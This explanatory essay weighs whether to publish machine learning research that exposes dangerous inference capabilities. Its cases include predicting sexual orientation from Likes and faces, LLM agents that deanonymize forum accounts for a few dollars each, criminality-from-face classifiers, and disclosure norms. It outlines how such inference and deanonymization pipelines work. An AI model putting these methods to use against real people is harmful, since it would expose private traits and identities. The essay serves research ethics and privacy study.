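# Publishing Machine Learning Research That Reveals Dangerous Inference Capabilities

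## What a dangerous inference finding is, and how it can be released

A machine learning model is a program that learns statistical patterns from examples and applies them to new cases. Researchers sometimes find that a model can predict facts people have kept private, such as their sexual orientation, their political views or the real name behind an anonymous account. Others find that a model can help someone do serious damage, for instance by weakening the encryption that protects the internet. Either kind of finding could warn the public, but it could also show someone how to do harm. Researchers can publish all of it, withhold some or all of it, or release it in stages. Some critics argue that certain studies should never be started.

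An inference capability is a model's ability to predict a fact about a person that they have not disclosed. A sensitive trait is one whose exposure can harm someone.

### How a model infers what people have not disclosed

People leave traces online, and many of those traces correlate with who they are. Personality researchers call them "behavioural residue", a term that the systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* applies to language patterns, smartphone metrics and counts of posts and followers. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) distinguishes data that a service records from information that someone can statistically predict from those records. Its example is a US retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and then sent them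 offers. An unmarried woman whose family finds the offers may be in danger, even if the prediction is wrong.

Their own study used Facebook Likes, which users click to endorse a page, a band or a photograph. It drew on 58,466 volunteers in the United States, who supplied their Likes and profiles through an app. The researchers built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 wherever a user had clicked. They then compressed the columns into 100 summary dimensions (30 for sexual orientation, where they had fewer users), each of which captures Likes that tend to occur together. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression, a formula that weights each dimension and converts the weighted sum into a probability, and tested it on users left out of the fitting.

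A model can infer a trait from a person's Likes even when no single Like reveals it. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the predictions relied on popular, weakly informative pages such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". The labels came from users who had filled in the "Interested in" field of their profiles. The owner of a model trained on people who disclose a trait can then apply it to people who do not. The same method works on photographs once a neural network has turned each image into a row of numbers. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used it to build the classifier of sexual orientation that they published in 2018.

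Large language models remove the need to collect labelled examples. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a forum user who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne because drivers there use that manoeuvre. Across 520 Reddit profiles and eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth, the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. The researchers labelled the profiles by reading them, so the figure measures agreement with careful readers, not with facts the users confirmed.

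Inference can expose personal details about anyone whose text someone pastes into a model. A leak, in which a model repeats personal data it memorised during training, threatens only people whose data were in the training set, as Staab and colleagues point out. Securing a database does not prevent inference, and removing names helps only partly, because commercial anonymisation tools left in the regional slang and context that the models used.

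Enough inferences about one person can identify them. Deanonymization means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record or account to a real person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise what an account's posts revealed, then gave the summary to an agent, a model that can search the web and act on what it finds. Each deanonymization attempt cost between one and four dollars.

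### Exposure, physical harm and digital harm

Some findings expose people by showing what can be inferred from their Likes, faces or forum posts. Those people usually cannot change the trait inferred, and the evidence is often already public. Other findings enable harm to bodies or machines. The standard case in biology is the H5N1 papers, two studies of how a bird flu virus could come to spread between mammals. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics beneath some of the internet's cryptography. Defenders can respond by moving to newer "post-quantum" encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics. By contrast, Lermen and colleagues observe that deanonymization typically has no defence once the data are out.

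Two older concepts, dual-use research and information hazards, cover both groups. Dual-use research produces results that can be used both to protect and to harm. *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) considers the dual-use problem especially acute in machine learning because so many advances there are general methods. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it.

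The definition covers only true information, so it excludes a mistaken claim that a model can detect some trait, although people may still suffer if an employer or a police force believes the claim. Bostrom also classifies hazards by what gets passed on. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared developer can work out alone, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to create the hazard. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility among many, even one already published. In this scheme, concealment also carries a risk, because an adversary who notices the effort to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

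### Reading the accuracy figures

The danger of a finding depends partly on how well the model works, which papers report in measures that are easy to confuse. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds.

Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + missed cases)

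The base rate is the share of the population that has the trait. Suppose a town has 10,000 inhabitants, of whom 500 have some trait, a base rate of 5%. A model flags 400 of those 500, and also flags 950 of the 9,500 who lack the trait, a false positive rate of 10%. Its recall is 400 ÷ 500, or 80%. Its precision is 400 ÷ 1,350, or about 30%, so seven in ten of the people it flags do not have the trait. If half the town had the trait, the same model would flag 4,000 people correctly and 500 wrongly, and its precision would be 89%. In general:

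Precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three people with the trait receive scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four people without it receive 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The person with the trait scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5.

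Kosinski and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.88 for telling gay men from straight men and 0.75 for women. For men, they wrote that the model discriminates correctly "in 88% of cases", where each case is a pair of one gay man and one straight man. This does not mean that 88% of the men the model calls gay are gay, because AUC does not account for base rates. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were labeled gay, close to the base rate in the invented town.

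Deanonymization papers tend to report precision and recall directly. In one test by Lermen and colleagues, the agent tried to name 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News from profiles the researchers had stripped of identifying details. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest, so its recall was 67% and its precision was 90%. Those users had all linked their real names to their accounts, which probably made them easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

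Their formula for precision has one more term than the one above, because a model can also name the wrong person when the right one is in the database. They used it to estimate that a version of their attack would still find at least 9% of identifiable users at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find. That estimate needs caution because, at such a base rate, 90% precision allows only about one false identification per million unmatched accounts. The researchers tested 5,000 unmatched accounts, far too few to establish a rate that low.

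### The release ladder

Researchers can choose how much of their work to release. The choices form a release ladder of six rungs, ordered from least to most helpful to a misuser: the claim, the method, the code, the data, the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and a working tool. The best-known case on the weights rung is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in successively larger versions during 2019, as *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) recounts.

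| Rung | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The news that something is possible | The cryptography statement by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Method | An account of how it works | Lermen and colleagues described their agent in outline and kept back the agent, prompts, code and processed data |
| Code | Programs that carry it out | Staab and colleagues released code, prompts and 525 synthetic examples, and kept back the real Reddit profiles |
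| Data | Records on which others can train a model | Kosinski and colleagues deposited their data in the project's database |
| Weights | The trained model itself | OpenAI's first, small version of GPT-2, in the account by Crootof |
| Tool | A finished product that demands no skill | A demonstration website, linked by Kosinski and colleagues, that predicted personality from Likes |

Each level of release helps a different kind of misuser, as Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) describe in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*. Finished software helps people with almost no technical ability or only a weak motive. Models, training data and code help people who have some ability but no access to good researchers. Publicity alone alerts people who had not realised that the technology could help them.

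How much a given level of release helps an attacker depends on the finding. Someone who knew only the method of the Likes study would still have needed thousands of labelled profiles to use it. The deanonymization attack runs on commercially available language models, so a competent programmer who has read the description needs much less. Researchers can always release more later, but they cannot take back what they have released.

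Publishing a finding means making it public on at least one of these rungs, and most of the papers above published some things and withheld others. Withholding means keeping back some or all of a finding with no fixed release date. Staged release means releasing it in steps, over time or to wider groups, with checks between the steps. Structured access is a related arrangement that lets people use a model or dataset under controls without ever receiving a copy.

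Declining to do the study is a different kind of choice, because it leaves no finding to release. Ashurst and colleagues list "research that should not be done" under the choice of research questions, separately from the duty to limit harm from work already under way. They cite the many scholars who demanded retraction of research that claimed to predict criminality from appearance. Those scholars objected to the premise of the work as well as its likely uses, so no release plan would have satisfied them.

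### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

Computer security has the most settled routine for handling dangerous findings. The routine, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), is to tell those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has done this work since 1988, defines it in the *CERT Guide to CVD* as gathering information from those who find flaws, sharing it among the parties concerned, and disclosing both the flaws and their remedies.

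Under the scheme in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the finder first reports the flaw to the software's vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary, and the recipient checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against others. An embargo follows, during which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. Under OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, maintainers prepare for this stage by setting up a private place to develop the patch and a list of those who will hear early. The vendor then builds and tests a fix, and the flaw and the fix are announced together. Installation comes last, so for a while attackers can read about a flaw that some machines still have.

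Machine learning researchers have borrowed parts of this practice. Staab and colleagues contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google before publishing and gave them access to all their data. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also moved up the replacement of their own encryption to the first half of 2027. The two companies will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

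The routine depends on somebody being able to fix the problem. Encryption can be replaced, though slowly, but no vendor can patch a decade of someone's forum posts. Lermen and colleagues also doubt that AI companies can block the attack, because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which ordinary users request all the time. In such a case, an embargo that waits for a fix could last indefinitely.

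### Where the four positions part

People who favor publishing as a warning believe that capable misusers already have the ability or soon will, and that the people at risk are those who don't know about it. People who oppose doing the study at all believe the harm starts when someone builds the classifier or lends credibility to its premise. Advocates of withholding the details think the claim alone can carry most of the warning, while the details mainly help attackers. Advocates of staged release think nobody can judge the danger well in advance, and that observation over time will improve that judgement.

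Much of the disagreement is about facts. The parties dispute whether the models detect what their makers claim, and whether a given paper helps attackers or defenders more. They also dispute counterfactual availability, which is whether a misuser would obtain the knowledge even if the paper never appeared, and therefore how long withholding the paper would delay misuse. They also disagree about whether the researchers, their employer, a journal or a government should make the decision.

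## The case for publishing as a warning

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski defended publishing their sexual orientation classifier as a way to warn the people such tools could expose. Kosinski had led the Facebook Likes study five years earlier, and he cites it as proof that such warnings work.

### Wang and Kosinski's reasons

In *Author Note*, a document they posted online to accompany the paper, Kosinski and Wang say the results disturbed them and that they thought for a long time about whether to make them public. They did not want to enable "the very risks that we were warning against". They decided to publish because they believed governments and companies were already using tools meant to read intimate traits from faces, and already held photographs of billions of people. Policymakers and LGBTQ people did not know about the risk. Kosinski and Wang believe people deserve to know and to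 have the chance to take preventive measures.

They add that the paper gave no advantage to anyone who wants to invade privacy, because it used off-the-shelf tools, public data and methods that computer vision specialists know well. They also deny having built a privacy-invading tool. They found that the numbers face recognition software uses to match photographs already differ between gay and straight faces, and they argue that the danger came from software already in wide use.

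Kosinski made the case more bluntly in an interview with Times Higher Education (Morgan 2018, *Michal Kosinski*), saying that telling people the flu virus is deadly "doesn't make it deadly". He also compared his work to setting off a bomb in the laboratory to show how much damage it can do, when others already have the bomb. He had held the face paper back for a year because he worried about hatred and his job. He published it because he came to think it "morally inexcusable" to keep the knowledge from people when he believed several governments were introducing such systems.

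Kosinski also objected to the outrage that can greet published research of this kind. He cited a 2014 paper by a Facebook data scientist and two Cornell University researchers, who had changed how many positive or negative posts users saw to test whether moods spread. Lawyers and politicians condemned it. Kosinski told Morgan that Facebook would continue such work and simply stop telling anyone. He offered no evidence that it had, but if he is right, punishing researchers who publish hides the work from the public without stopping it. He also said that after the reaction to the face paper, none of his students would ever do anything similar.

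### What the argument needs

The claim that governments and firms already use such tools supports publication only if they use them for this kind of inference. Matching a suspect's face to a photograph is a different task from guessing whether someone is gay. Kosinski and Wang link to patents and two news articles as evidence. One article covers the tracking of crime suspects in China, which Morgan found "rather distinct from profiling people's intimate traits". The other covers an Israeli start-up that claims to recognise likely terrorists and paedophiles by their faces. That is closer to guessing whether someone is gay, but a company's claim or a patent shows only that somebody had the idea, not that the method works or that anyone has used it against gay people.

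The paper's use of standard methods is not enough to show that it gave misusers no advantage. A misuser may lack only the knowledge that something is possible, and Bostrom counts that knowledge as a hazard in itself. The easier the method, the more useful that knowledge is to someone who had not thought of it. Kosinski conceded part of this when he told Morgan that his warnings might give "some bad guys some bad ideas", although he thought most of them knew already. That is plausible for an intelligence service with its own researchers, but less so for a blackmailer or a small police force.

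The amount of detail in a warning also matters. In the AI Now Institute's *Some AI just shouldn't exist*, Sarah Myers West objects to researchers who say they only want to show how frightening these systems are but then "explain in explicit detail how you would create such a system". Kosinski and Wang released more than their method, since their note also links to the anonymised data. Other researchers would need those data to recheck the original calculations, but the two later studies that the note cites as successful replications used data collected independently.

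The claim that people deserve to know combines a practical argument with a moral one. The practical argument is that people who have been warned can protect themselves, but "Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial ..." is pessimistic about this. It argues that few people would cover their faces, and that laws that bind Facebook will not bind hackers or foreign intelligence services. Some revealing grooming choices are unconscious, so hiding them could mean changing how one lives. The paper concludes that the safety of gay people depends more on tolerance and human rights than on privacy. That may be true, but tolerance is scarcest in the countries where exposure is most dangerous.

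The moral argument is that people are owed the truth about a danger even if they can do little about it. This argument depends on the danger being real. It also supports releasing much less than the authors released, since a bare announcement with some credible backing would tell people the truth they are owed.

### The dispute with GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign

In September 2017, after the journal had accepted the paper but before it appeared in print, two American organisations attacked it in a joint press release. GLAAD monitors how the media portray LGBTQ people, and the Human Rights Campaign (HRC) lobbies for their rights. In the release, which the news site Towleroad reprinted, GLAAD's Jim Halloran said, "Technology cannot identify someone's sexual orientation." The groups listed what they saw as flaws, including the lack of non-white subjects, and urged journalists to report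 them. HRC's Ashland Johnson called the paper "junk science" that could help a brutal regime persecute people it believed to be gay. The groups also feared for heterosexual people whom such a system might wrongly label as gay.

The researchers responded within days, accusing the groups of a "smear campaign", according to the headline of The Advocate's *'Gaydar' AI Researchers Accuse HRC, GLAAD of 'Smear Campaign'*. They pointed out that the paper had passed peer review, which the press release denied. They acknowledged studying only white people but said this did not invalidate the result for the people they had studied. They argued that if the findings were wrong, they had raised a false alarm in good faith, but if the findings were right, the two groups were leading the people they represent to disregard a true warning. They also saw a contradiction in saying both that the technology cannot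 detect sexual orientation and that a regime could use it to find gay people.

There is no contradiction, because a police force that trusts a useless classifier can still arrest the people it flags, whether gay or straight. A paper from Stanford could persuade an official that such a tool is worth buying, so even a false alarm that researchers raise in good faith can do harm. The groups' flat denial was also risky. If the classifier works even moderately well, people who hear that it cannot work have no reason to be careful with their photographs.

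Kosinski told Morgan that he received death threats after the paper came out, and that a campus police officer stood guard outside his door.

### The Facebook Likes study as a test

Kosinski and Wang say that Kosinski's earlier papers "raised enough alarm to effect policy change". Their example is the 2013 study in which Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook pages people had liked to predict private traits. The traits ranged from visible to intimate, and the model's AUC ranged from nearly perfect to modestly better than chance.

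| What the model had to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American and white American users | 0.95 |
| Men and women | 0.93 |
| Gay and straight men | 0.88 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 |
| Christians and Muslims | 0.82 |
| Gay and straight women | 0.75 |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, cigarettes or drugs | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| Whether a user's parents stayed together until the user was 21 | 0.60 |

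For traits measured on a scale, they reported the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience (a personality trait), 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. When people take the openness questionnaire twice, their scores correlate at only 0.50, so the Likes were almost as informative as the test. Even one randomly chosen Like gave the model some information, and each further Like added less than the one before.

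"Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior" warned that companies, governments or even Facebook friends could make such predictions about large numbers of people without their consent or knowledge. Anyone could try it because Likes were then "publicly available by default", which the University of Cambridge also stressed in its press release.

According to Kosinski and Wang, Facebook turned off public visibility for Likes within a few weeks of publication. Stillwell and Kosinski (2015) say the same in *myPersonality Project website*, a statement about the app that supplied the data. They add that Facebook's science and legal teams reviewed the paper and sent them questions. Morgan repeats the claim about Likes as fact. None of the three accounts gives an exact date for the change or names an announcement by Facebook.

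Other evidence complicates the claim. Stillwell and Kosinski write that liking a page had "always" been a public action, but two months before the paper appeared, Richter (2013) explained for Facebook in *Protecting Your Privacy in Graph Search* that users could already choose who saw each category of their Likes. Richter was responding to public concern about Graph Search, a new tool for searching what people had shared, so Facebook had another reason to revisit its settings that spring. Eight years later, *How to Hide Facebook Likes* (Sanhz, 2021), a guide on a small technology site, described the categories as "set to public by default". Facebook may have changed the default and later changed it back, or the original change may have been narrower than Stillwell and Kosinski remember.

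The public default at the time of publication is well documented, as is users' ability to override it. The evidence that the default changed comes from the authors and from people repeating their account. The claim that publication caused the change is based on its timing and on questions Facebook reportedly asked. Stillwell and Kosinski are more cautious elsewhere in their statement, writing that their publications "seem to have inspired" changes to Facebook's policies.

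### Cambridge Analytica

The same research also reached people who wanted to use it. Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, about how the firm obtained its data, alleges that the firm and its affiliate SCL Elections learned of the Cambridge research in late 2013 or early 2014. SCL's representatives then approached academics at the university about turning it into a business, and one of them, the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan, agreed.

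Kogan already had a Facebook app. In the summer of 2014 the project paid Americans a few dollars each to answer survey questions and connect their Facebook accounts, promising not to collect their names or other identifying information. The app collected their Facebook IDs anyway, along with their Likes and those of their friends. Kogan trained a model on the people who had answered the survey and used it to score their friends. Some 250,000 to 270,000 participants gave the project access to data on 50 to 65 million other people. The Federal Trade Commission described the process as "inspired by original research by others at the University of Cambridge". In December 2019 it ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users, as GigaLaw's *FTC Opinion Says Cambridge Analytica Deceived 250,000+ Facebook Users* (2019) reports.

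The Commission described research in which a model could judge personality better than a spouse can, but it did not name a paper. Kosinski and others published that result only in 2015, so the complaint is better evidence of a link to the Cambridge research as a whole than to the 2013 paper alone.

In the 2013 paper, Kosinski and colleagues also listed commercial uses before they turned to the dangers. They suggested that insurance advertisements could stress security to neurotic people and threats to emotionally stable ones. In a 2016 talk, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, used the example of a gun-rights advertisement about burglary for a "neurotic and conscientious audience". Kosinski told Morgan that the paper's main framing was privacy, and complained that audiences preferred to ask why liking curly fries predicts intelligence.

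Stillwell and Kosinski deny that the firm ever had access to their data, algorithms or expertise, and say they rejected Kogan's offer in 2014. They acknowledge that Kogan and his students had used their data for academic projects in 2013 and 2014, and that he later gave assurances that he had deleted it and never used it for the firm. Gizmodo reports an email in which Kogan gave a conflicting account, saying that Stillwell and Kosinski had planned to help with the predictions but lost their place in the project over a disagreement about payment. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the answer.

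Sharing the data carried a separate risk. In 2018 Stillwell and Kosinski learned that a professor with access to the anonymised records had left login details in a public file online. They closed the account and stopped sharing the data that same month. Warning people about the privacy risk had never required giving other academics the records.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, later examined the firm's computers and concluded that Cambridge Analytica had built its models mainly from "off the shelf" analytical tools, and that some of its staff worried about their leaders' claims of influence (ICO, 2020). This supports Kosinski's view that the firm had no remarkable technique. It also shows that a misuser with the idea and the data could do much with ordinary tools. The findings do not establish whether the personality scores changed anyone's vote.

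Hiding Likes from strangers would probably not have stopped Kogan, because his app collected them through an interface that Facebook had opened to developers. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop apps from collecting data about users' friends, but it gave existing apps a year to comply. According to the Federal Trade Commission, that extra year made Kogan an appealing partner. The Commission did not say why Facebook made the change.

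There is thus better evidence that the research reached a misuser than that it led to protection. This does not prove that publication did more harm than good, since the firm had money, Kogan had relevant expertise, and they might have found the method elsewhere. But much of the public response came only after the misuse. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty to the ICO in 2019. Kosinski told Morgan it was "great" that the firm had talked about its methods, because this made the public aware of something he had been trying to tell them for years.

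### Race in medical images

A warning is more likely to work when the people who hear it control the system that causes the danger. In 2022 the radiologist Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that standard neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally cannot do. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. The team tested whether the models were relying on obvious differences between groups, but body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55. The models could still predict race when the researchers cropped the images or added noise.

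Hospitals usually record patients' race, so the finding was of little use to a snooper. The danger was that a model built to detect disease might also pick up race and make more mistakes for some groups without doctors noticing. Hospitals can test for this by comparing error rates between groups, and regulators can require manufacturers to do the same.

American regulators have taken some steps in that direction. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule requiring hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. That duty is hard to apply to X-rays, because an image has no entry marked "race", but the rule's general ban on discrimination still applies. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration addressed the problem more directly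 in draft guidance, asking makers of AI-enabled devices to assess performance across demographic groups. Both steps followed years of wider concern about bias in medical algorithms, so it is hard to credit either to the X-ray study alone.

In 2024 Yuzhe Yang, Gichoya and others reported in *Nature Medicine* that corrections which made a model fairer on data from one source often failed on data from another. Hospitals therefore need to check a model on their own patients, even if its manufacturer has already corrected it.

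## The case against doing such studies at all

Some critics think researchers should never have run certain studies, whether or not they published the results. They argue that inferring character from faces revives a discredited science, that publication lends authority to tools that hurt people even when the tools are inaccurate, and that the people in the data never agreed to take part.

A study may fail on one of these counts but not the others. Ashurst and colleagues likewise separate research integrity, harm to people during the research, and downstream consequences. They warn that fixing one problem can worsen another. For example, stronger privacy protection for research subjects can enable a study that is later used to invade other people's privacy.

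### The charge of physiognomy

Physiognomy is the practice of judging people's character from their appearance. The Swiss theologian Johann Kaspar Lavater popularised it in the eighteenth century by collecting and classifying facial features. Phrenology, which began with the German physiologist Franz Josef Gall, read character from the shape of the skull. The British statistician Francis Galton later tried to find the features that criminals share by making composite portraits of people charged with crimes, but he failed.

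In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Stark and Hutson argue that computer vision has revived these practices. They define "physiognomic AI" as using software to infer or rank such things as people's character, abilities, future prospects or membership of a legally protected group from their bodies or behaviour.

Stark and Hutson's first scientific objection is that researchers attach a word to each photograph and then treat the word as a fact about the person. They accuse Wang and Kosinski of using "character" to cover personality, life experience and social behaviour in a paper that set out to measure sexual orientation, which is none of these. They argue that such a vague target lets researchers produce endless analyses without ever measuring what they claim to study. They also argue that nobody can turn scattered impressions of faces into a general rule and then apply it to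 one person. They call reliable judgement of character from appearance "epistemologically impossible", and conclude that more data cannot help.

The objection about labels is serious, and it is strongest against studies of criminality. It is weaker against studies of traits that people can report about themselves. The claim that such inference is impossible goes too far. A classifier estimates something about an individual from a pattern in a group, as a doctor does with a risk score. The estimate may be poor, but researchers have to measure how poor, and they also need experiments to learn whether face models detect anything beyond grooming and camera angle.

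The definition is also very wide. Stark and Hutson hold that even software that only detects faces in pictures makes a crude physiognomic judgement, because failing to recognise someone as having a face degrades them. Their definition covers inferring race from a body, so it would include the X-ray study by Gichoya and colleagues, which alerted hospitals to a possible source of bias. Stark and Hutson expect the objection that they group harmless technologies with harmful ones, and reply that many common technologies do rest on physiognomic assumptions.

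Their remedies mostly concern how the technology is used. They want American lawmakers to declare physiognomic AI unfair and deceptive in itself, prohibit it under biometric privacy law, and keep it out of places like hotels, restaurants and theatres. The European Union has since adopted some similar restrictions. Its 2024 AI Act bans most systems that infer traits such as sexual orientation or political opinions from biometric data, but exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Someone who wants to stop the research as well has to show that the study itself does harm, regardless of how the law treats products.

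### Criminality from faces

The best-known attempt to identify criminals by their faces was by two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, who collected identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, classed 730 of them as criminals, and trained four classifiers to tell the groups apart. The best classifier was right 89.5% of the time. Wu and Zhang wrote that they had expected to refute physiognomy and found the opposite. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) defends the original paper and reprints it.

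The problem was that the two groups of photographs came from different sources. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects whose pictures the Chinese authorities had published, and a city police department supplied the rest. The other 1,126 pictures came from the web. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) point out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that any consistent difference between the police and web photographs would separate the two groups perfectly, and that a neural network will find such a difference if it exists.

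Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped out clothing and taken steps against differences in cameras and image compression. They had also assigned the labels at random and retrained the classifiers, which then did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the classifiers had not simply memorised the faces, but it does not rule out a difference between the sources, because shuffling the labels would hide that pattern too. They conceded that treating court convictions as the truth was "a serious oversight". They had no information on the men's social and economic status, and speculated that accuracy would fall if they could control for it, in which case the classifiers may partly have been detecting poverty.

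They also accused their critics of ignoring base rates. Using a crime rate of 0.36% for China, a recall of 89% and a false positive rate of 7%, they calculated that a man whom the classifier flags has only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. They offered this as reassurance and said they strongly opposed any practical use. But anyone who expects the police to use the tool anyway will find the same figures alarming, since it would flag about 22 innocent men for every offender it flagged.

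Bowyer and colleagues doubt that any data could justify the idea of detecting criminality from faces. They imagine five photographs of one man: before he has ever thought of committing a crime, after he has decided to, after he has done it, after his conviction and after his release. A developer must decide which of them to label "criminal". Labelling all five implies that some people are born criminals and that their faces show it. Any other choice implies that an intention, an act or a verdict changes a face. Changes in the law can also make an act criminal without changing anyone's face. Marital rape, for example, became a crime across the American states only between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s. The thought experiment refutes the idea that there is a criminal face, but it does not show that a classifier must perform at chance, because hardship could both mark a face and make a conviction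 more likely.

In 2020 Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall reported in the *Journal of Big Data* that they could distinguish "criminal" from "non-criminal" faces with 97% accuracy. All their "criminal" pictures were police mugshots that had been printed and later digitised with one model of camera. Their "non-criminal" pictures were live photographs from five other collections, stored in a different file format and originally in colour. A mugshot also shows only that someone was arrested, not that a court convicted them.

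Bowyer and colleagues trained a much simpler program, which records only the direction of edges in small patches of an image. They used 1,721 mugshots from a collection of the same kind and 1,721 ordinary photographs, holding back 40% for testing. The program sorted the held-back pictures with 95.9% accuracy. They then tried it on 689 portraits from a third collection. They expected almost none of the people pictured to have a conviction, but the program labelled 63% of them criminals. It had learned to recognise which archive a picture came from. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper in which the examples for each label come entirely from a separate source.

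Hashemi and Hall retracted their paper because they had not sought their ethics committee's approval before using human biometric data, not because the result was worthless. Approval would have met that objection without making the result any better.

### The Harrisburg paper and the open letter

In May 2020 Harrisburg University announced software that it said could predict criminality from a photograph "with 80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias" and was meant to help police prevent crime. One of the researchers had been a New York police officer. The university took the announcement down after heavy criticism and later reissued it in the same words, as VentureBeat reported in *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*. The announcement named Springer, part of Springer Nature, as the publisher.

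A group called the Coalition for Critical Technology responded with an open letter dated 22 June, which about 1,700 researchers and practitioners signed. According to Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality is inherently discriminatory*, they made three demands:

- Springer should publicly withdraw its offer to publish and explain the criteria it had used to judge the study.
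- Springer should condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and acknowledge its part in encouraging such work.
- All publishers should refuse similar studies in future.

The signatories argued that no such system can be free of racial bias, because the category of "criminality" is itself racially biased. American police and courts treat people of colour more harshly than white people in similar situations, so arrest and conviction records partly reflect that treatment. A bigger sample of the same records would reproduce the bias, which makes this a stronger objection than a complaint about unrepresentative photographs. The signatories also feared that a major publisher's name would help legitimise "repeatedly debunked, socially harmful research" and lead to its use.

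Springer said on 23 June that it would not publish the paper. Two days later it told VentureBeat that it had never accepted the paper. It said the series editor had decided on 16 June to reject it and had told the authors on 22 June. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) cites the case as one in which outside researchers pressed a publisher to withdraw a paper. By Springer's dates, however, the editor decided six days before the date on the letter, though the outcry in May may have influenced the decision. Springer did not respond to the letter's other demands. It also kept the reviewers' reasons confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected the paper because of its methods, its premise or the publicity.

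The fear that publication lends authority to bad tools is plausible in the Harrisburg case, because the university itself was promoting the software to the police. But the paper never appeared, so the case cannot show how often this happens. The evidence of demand for such tools is clearer. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial intelligence experts issue urgent warning against facial scanning* reports that both companies and governments are attracted to the idea of reading people's inner nature, although its scientific justification is highly questionable. Consumers can buy such tools too. A writer for McGill University, who blames AI and "fatally flawed research" for the return of physiognomy, gave an app a photograph of himself. It told him that his square jaw signalled long-term commitment and that his face resembled Dwight Eisenhower's. Such products may owe something to the prestige of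 published research, but people believed in reading faces long before machine learning existed.

### Uyghur faces, DNA and consent

Software that recognises ethnicity raises a different problem, because it may well work. Bowyer and colleagues accept that cameras can distinguish Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-west China, from the Han majority. Marketing material that came to light in 2019 showed that the Chinese company Hikvision had advertised such a camera. A more accurate camera would make it easier to track people whom the state already persecutes, so criticising this research as unsound misses the danger.

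One disputed paper, published in a data-mining journal from the American publisher Wiley, used AI to predict from facial features whether a person was Uyghur, Tibetan or Korean. After critics attacked it online, the journal's editor-in-chief, Witold Pedrycz, said it had passed a "stringent editorial process". He wrote that facial recognition, like other technologies, could serve malicious purposes, and denied that Wiley would be responsible for harmful uses, Coda Story reported.

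According to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, Curtin University in Australia concluded that Wanquan Liu, a co-author of the paper and then a professor there, had obtained neither informed consent nor the required ethical approvals. Liu refused to answer parts of the investigation and left for a Chinese university. Wiley told IPVM that it was reviewing the paper.

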